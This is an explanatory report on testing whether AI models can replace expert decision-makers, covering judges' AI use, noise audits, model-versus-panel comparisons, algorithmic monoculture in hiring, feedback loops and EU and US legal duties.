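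Private arbitration, in which the parties agree to let someone other than a court decide, is further ahead. The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI system to resolve disputes faster and more cheaply, and Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, is working on it. *All rise for JudgeGPT* (Feiner, 2026) contrasts such a system with judges who have more casework than time. Consent protects the parties only if both had a choice, and a customer who accepted a company's standard terms may not have had one.

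### What courts allowed by late 2026

American courts used AI to assist judges but did not let it replace them. In February 2026, a federal appeals court repeated a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", according to Legaltech Monitor's *In Opinion Footnote 5th Circuit Calls Out Trial Judges AI Use* (2026). A legal fellow quoted in Cade's *UNC Law holds mock AI jury* considers an AI jury impossible under current US law. Volokh himself expects that AI judges would require changes to the federal and state constitutions.

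AI assistance is common among judges but mostly light. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026) surveyed a random sample of federal judges. Xira reports that 30% used AI for legal research, the most common use. Only 5.4% used a specialised legal tool daily, and 0.9% a general-purpose one.

Some judges have described how they used language models. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked one whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, though the outcome of the case did not depend on the answer. In England, Lord Justice Birss put a paragraph by ChatGPT into a judgment. *The "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) quotes his explanation that he already knew the answer and had been about to write the same thing.

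Birss could check the paragraph because he knew the law, so ChatGPT saved him time without changing the decision. A tool can make a ruling more accurate only by adding something the judge did not already know, and the judge then needs another way to check it.

In *AI-Judicial Simulation*, Akdemir, Lim and colleagues (2026) examine "simulated judgments", a more ambitious arrangement in which language models help to write the opinion while the judge keeps final control and takes responsibility for the decision. How much control the judge has in practice depends on whether they form a view before reading the draft. A judge who does can notice where the draft goes wrong, but one who reads it first may simply adopt its conclusion. Reviewers in Texas faced a similar risk because they saw GRADE's score before giving their own. Posner expects judges to rely increasingly on such tools without always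 saying so, in which case neither the parties nor an appeal court could tell whether the judge had formed a view first.

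## How to test a proposed replacement for accuracy and for cost

An organisation can learn most of what it needs to know about a proposed model before the model decides any real cases. Much of the testing measures the experts' error rate, because the model's error rate is of little use without theirs for comparison.

### Defining a correct decision

The organisation should first write down what counts as a correct decision and who could know whether one was made. A lender might define a correct approval as a loan that the borrower repays, which it will know within a few years. A benefits office might define a correct decision as the one the law requires, which a tribunal could settle after hearing all the evidence. If nobody could ever know whether a decision was correct, the test can show only that the model makes similar decisions more cheaply. Developers face the same choice of standard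 when they pick a training label. The organisation must choose before it sees the results, or people can pick whichever standard favours the model.

The organisation also needs a rough estimate of what an error costs. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) asked executives at one company how much the company would lose if the best assessment of a case was $100,000 and an employee assessed it at $115,000 or $85,000. Over a year's assessments, the executives' estimates added up to billions of dollars.

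### Running a noise audit

In a noise audit, several experts independently judge the same cases. Insurance Thought Leadership reports that in 2015 Kahneman gave a series of cases to 48 underwriters, the employees who price policies, at a large insurance company. *How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021) reports that the median difference between underwriters pricing the same policy was 55%. Among claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, it was 43%. Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, who later described the audit in a book, asked 828 executives in various industries how much variation they expected between experts, and the median answer was 10%. One senior executive estimated that noise in underwriting cost the insurer hundreds of millions of dollars a year, since it loses customers when it quotes too high and loses money when it quotes too low.

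Such a figure is the gap between two people's answers divided by the average of the two answers. If one employee assesses a case at $600 and another at $1,000, the gap is $400 and the average is $800, so the difference is 50%. Kahneman and colleagues call the average of these percentages across every pair of employees the noise index.

Audits at two unnamed financial firms tested about 70 employees at one and 50 at the other. Managers wrote realistic case files, and each employee spent about half a day on two to four of them. Everyone took part on the same day so nobody could pass on information, and the employees did not know the study was about consistency. Executives had expected differences of 5% to 10%, but the noise index, which measures those differences, averaged 48% at one firm and 60% at the other. Employees with at least five years' experience disagreed about as much as everyone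 else.

A firm can convert its noise index into the σ of the house-price example. If judgements follow a bell curve, the average gap between two people is about 1.13σ, so an index of 48% means that σ is roughly 43% of the average judgement. For the average of a panel of five, the equivalent figure is about 19%. A model that typically differs by 25% from the average of all the firm's experts should therefore beat one employee and lose to a panel of five. If the firm compares this model with panels of five on new cases, the typical gap will be about 31% (√(25² + 19²)), because each panel's average is also off by about 19%. The firm doesn't need to know the correct answers for any of these calculations.

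The audit may also reveal a cheaper remedy than a model. If one underwriter quotes 10% more than colleagues on every policy, the firm can correct that person's figures. This doesn't work when underwriters disagree about which policies are riskier. In Contagious' *Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony on the blind spots of judgement*, Kahneman singles out this kind of noise as the important one. Giving people a few of the same cases again some weeks later shows how much each person's own judgements vary.

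An office that assigns cases at random can use its existing records to check how consistent its staff's decisions are. A book extract in Marketplace's *When noise influences decision making* (2021) cites a study of American asylum judges who received cases at random, in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%.

### Looking for shared error

Experts can agree with each other and still be wrong, as the experts who judged ears of corn were, so a low noise index is not evidence of accuracy. To find errors that most of the experts make, the organisation needs evidence from another source. Outcomes are the obvious one, but a lender almost never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, which is known as the selective labels problem. The lender can find out by approving a small random sample of the applications it would normally refuse, but a hospital or a criminal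 court often cannot take that kind of risk.

An audit can help where outcomes are missing. Someone with more time and better information, such as an inspector who visits the house, reinvestigates a random sample of past cases.

Successful appeals are cheaper to collect but harder to interpret. Suppose an office refuses 1,000 people, of whom 50 appeal and 20 win. If the appeal decisions are right, at least 2% of the refusals were wrong. The figure would be 40% if the people who did not appeal had equally strong cases. Appeals also reveal few mistaken approvals, because the people who benefit have no reason to appeal.

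The organisation can also plant cases with known answers among the ordinary ones, such as old files where the truth came out later. A few dozen are not enough to show that an error is rare. If an expert gets all of 30 planted cases right, the true error rate on such cases could still be almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level. If the expert gets all of 300 right, the rate is unlikely to be above 1%. If most experts err in the same direction on the same planted cases, a model trained on their decisions will probably get those cases wrong too.

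### Comparing the model on new cases

The organisation should give the model and the experts cases that were not used to build the model, and score both against the best available evidence of the right answer. Comparing the model with one expert shows whether it would improve on the usual practice, and comparing it with a panel shows whether paying more people would produce more accurate decisions. The panel should not also supply the answers used for scoring, because it would then get a perfect score even if its decisions were wrong.

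The test should also include a simple formula. Kahneman and colleagues suggest combining six to eight facts plainly related to the outcome, with equal weights like those Dawes tested. Building such a formula requires no outcome data. Armstrong cites a study of how 38 New Zealand judges sentenced sex offenders. Its model, built from 67 offenders and tested on 22 others, was about as accurate as a formula that gave equal weight to each factor the judges used. If a vendor's model does no better than such a formula, the organisation can use the formula, which costs almost nothing and which anyone can check.

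Overall results can hide problems in particular groups or jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used models from the company pymetrics. Applicants play online games, and a model compares their play with that of at least 50 current employees in the role and with random profiles from pymetrics' database. The employer chooses which employees to include, so the model learns partly from the employer's earlier hiring decisions.

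Among applicants who stated their race, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90. This passes the American "four-fifths rule", under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. But when the researchers examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed the rule for Black applicants by a statistically significant shortfall. Those positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants.

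Selection rates alone do not show who was right for the job. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the games predict performance. An organisation that knows the correct answers should also report wrong refusals and wrong approvals for each group.

### An example with 10,000 decisions a year

Suppose an office makes 10,000 decisions a year, with the invented costs and error rates below. Before it can use the model, the office spends 500,000 on training labels, paying a panel of five to judge 2,000 past cases.

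| | One expert | Panel of five | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per decision | 50 | 250 | 1 |
| Cost in the first year | 500,000 | 2,500,000 | 510,000 |
| Cost in each later year | 500,000 | 2,500,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors per year | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

The model is an improvement on one expert. In the first year it prevents 800 errors and costs 10,000 more, or 12.50 per error prevented. In each later year it prevents another 800 errors and saves 490,000.

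The model makes 200 more errors a year than the panel but, after the first year, costs 2,490,000 less annually, which saves 12,450 for each additional error. If a typical error costs the office and the people affected more than that, the panel is worth the extra money.

Vendors are more likely to show a comparison with one expert than with a panel, and that comparison needs a much smaller test. If the expert's error rate is 20% and the model's is 12%, a tester needs about 330 cases for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the panel's error rate is 10%, the same chance of detecting a difference between the panel and the model takes about 3,800 cases for each. Using the same cases for both usually reduces these numbers. A test with 300 cases would probably show no significant difference between the model and the panel, even though the panel makes a sixth fewer errors.

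Now suppose the model is only as accurate as the expert, so both make 2,000 errors in 10,000 decisions. Because each of the model's decisions costs so little, the office starts making 30,000 decisions a year. Its costs fall from 500,000 to 30,000, but it now makes 6,000 errors at the same error rate.

Whether this does harm depends on what used to happen in the other 20,000 cases. If they are patients who previously went unexamined, 16,000 more people get a correct result. If they are people the office would previously have left alone but now investigates for fraud, some of the 4,000 extra errors are wrongful accusations. The office should therefore forecast how many decisions it will make with the model and multiply that number by the error rate.

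### When many institutions use the same model

A test at one institution cannot show what happens when its competitors buy the same product, a situation researchers call algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) describes the concern that an applicant whom the shared model rates poorly may be rejected everywhere, and argues that monoculture carries risks even if the model is more accurate on individual cases and conditions never change unexpectedly.

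Bommasani and colleagues studied real job applications made through pymetrics. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, and four independent decisions at that rate would all be rejections only about 3% of the time. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none. The researchers' comparison with chance accounts for how selective each position was, and it still shows that applicants were rejected for every position more often than chance would produce.

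Independent employers would also reject some people repeatedly, because some applicants are weaker than others. The researchers compared pymetrics with an earlier study that sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies, where total rejection was about as common as chance predicts. That study deliberately made its applicants equally appealing, so there were no weak candidates for every company to reject. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the excess total rejection at pymetrics comes from the shared supplier.

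Some of it probably does. The company reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad day can affect every application in that period. Also, 42 of its models served more than one employer and gave an applicant the same score at each.

Bommasani and colleagues also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models. At least 52 models would have recommended each applicant. But when the simulated applicants applied only to positions linked to their real choices, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

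Models bought from different suppliers may still fail the same people if they were trained on the same data. Bommasani (2022) found in *Picking on the Same Person* that sharing training data reliably made bad results fall on the same people more often. Two hospitals that train separate models on one panel's labels could therefore fail the same patients.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think critics have overstated the danger of many firms sharing one model. If 90 firms each hire a different one of 100 candidates, ten are left without a job whether or not the firms share a model. Sharing a model changes who those ten are, and it may make discrimination easier to find because there is only one ranking to examine. They take more seriously the objection that firms relying on a single model lose the information in varied judgements and rarely try unfamiliar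 kinds of candidate. Combining many models into one could recover much of that information, but they doubt this is practical.

Their argument about numbers works for jobs but not for decisions without a fixed number of places, such as loans. Suppose that five lenders each wrongly refuse 12% of good borrowers. If they share a model, all five refuse the same 12%. If their errors are independent, almost every good borrower can get a loan from at least one of them. But independent errors also help borrowers who cannot repay. If each lender wrongly accepts 12% of these borrowers, 47% can get a loan from at least one of the five, compared with 12% under a shared model.

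*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) summarises an argument by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman that excluding the same people everywhere is unfair even when overall accuracy is high. A regulator who accepts this needs data that track applicants across institutions, which no single employer or lender has.

### Retraining on the model's own decisions

Models need new training data when the kinds of cases change. If the experts have left, the only recent decisions are the model's own. A model retrained on those decisions may agree with 99% of them, but this shows only that it reproduces the old model's decisions.

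*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) proves a limit on how much bias can build up in this way. Suppose that each new batch of data contains m cases labelled by people and k labelled by the model, and that each round of training adds at most δ to the bias already in the data. The total added bias is then at most

δ(m + k)/m.

The model's labels make up a share q = k/(m + k) of each batch, so each round carries over that share of the earlier bias. The total bias approaches δ(1 + q + q² + …) = δ/(1 − q).

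If δ is one percentage point, the added bias cannot exceed two points when people label half of the new cases, or ten points when they label a tenth. There is no limit when they label none. Even a large supply of human labels won't remove errors shared by the people who provide them, because the labels only stop the model from drifting away from those people.

### Checks after the model is in use

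The office in the cost example could send 500 randomly chosen cases a year to the panel. This would cost 125,000 and raise the model's yearly cost to 135,000, still much less than the 500,000 for one expert per case. The office could then estimate how often the model and panel disagree, to within about three percentage points. The sample should include cases where the model is confident, because a shared error can produce confident mistakes.

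The reviewers should decide before they see the model's answer, unlike the reviewers at the University of Texas, who saw GRADE's score first. These blind reviews also provide human labels for retraining. Planted cases among the 500 can test whether the reviewers still notice errors, including ones they might share with the model.

Appeals can also reveal a model's errors if the person who hears them judges the case afresh and can reverse the result. Several successful appeals about the same kind of case suggest a fault in the model rather than bad luck. But people can appeal only if they know they were refused and why, so appeals cannot replace random sampling.

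Random choice can also reduce exclusion across institutions. According to Hedden and Raghavan, Creel proposes that individual firms randomise part of their selection. A firm that did so would also learn how well some of the people its model normally rejects perform at work.

### Legal duties in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires several of these tests for systems it classes as high-risk, including those used in hiring. In the European Commission's current text, Article 10 requires developers to manage how they label their data and to state what they assume the data measure. They must also look for harmful biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Article 9 requires them to test the system before release, against measures and thresholds set in advance. Article 15 requires them to state the system's accuracy in its instructions and to reduce feedback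 loops in systems that keep learning after release.

Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to override or stop it, and the developer must enable them to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this focus on developers, because over-reliance also depends on the system's design and the setting in which people use it.

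None of these duties applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also lets organisations that use AI systems process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, which makes it easier to report results by group.

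The four articles do not require comparing a system with the experts it would replace, a panel, or a simple formula. A developer could therefore declare an accuracy of 88% without disclosing that a panel reaches 90%.

American law deals mainly with discrimination. The four-fifths rule comes from federal employment law, but Bommasani and colleagues note that a 2025 executive order has put the legal theory behind it in doubt. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of hiring systems, although employers have some discretion in deciding whether it covers them. The city's guidance also allows a vendor to pool data from several employers, which can hide differences between positions. Both the four-fifths rule and the city's audits compare selection rates, so a system that chose applicants at random would usually pass.
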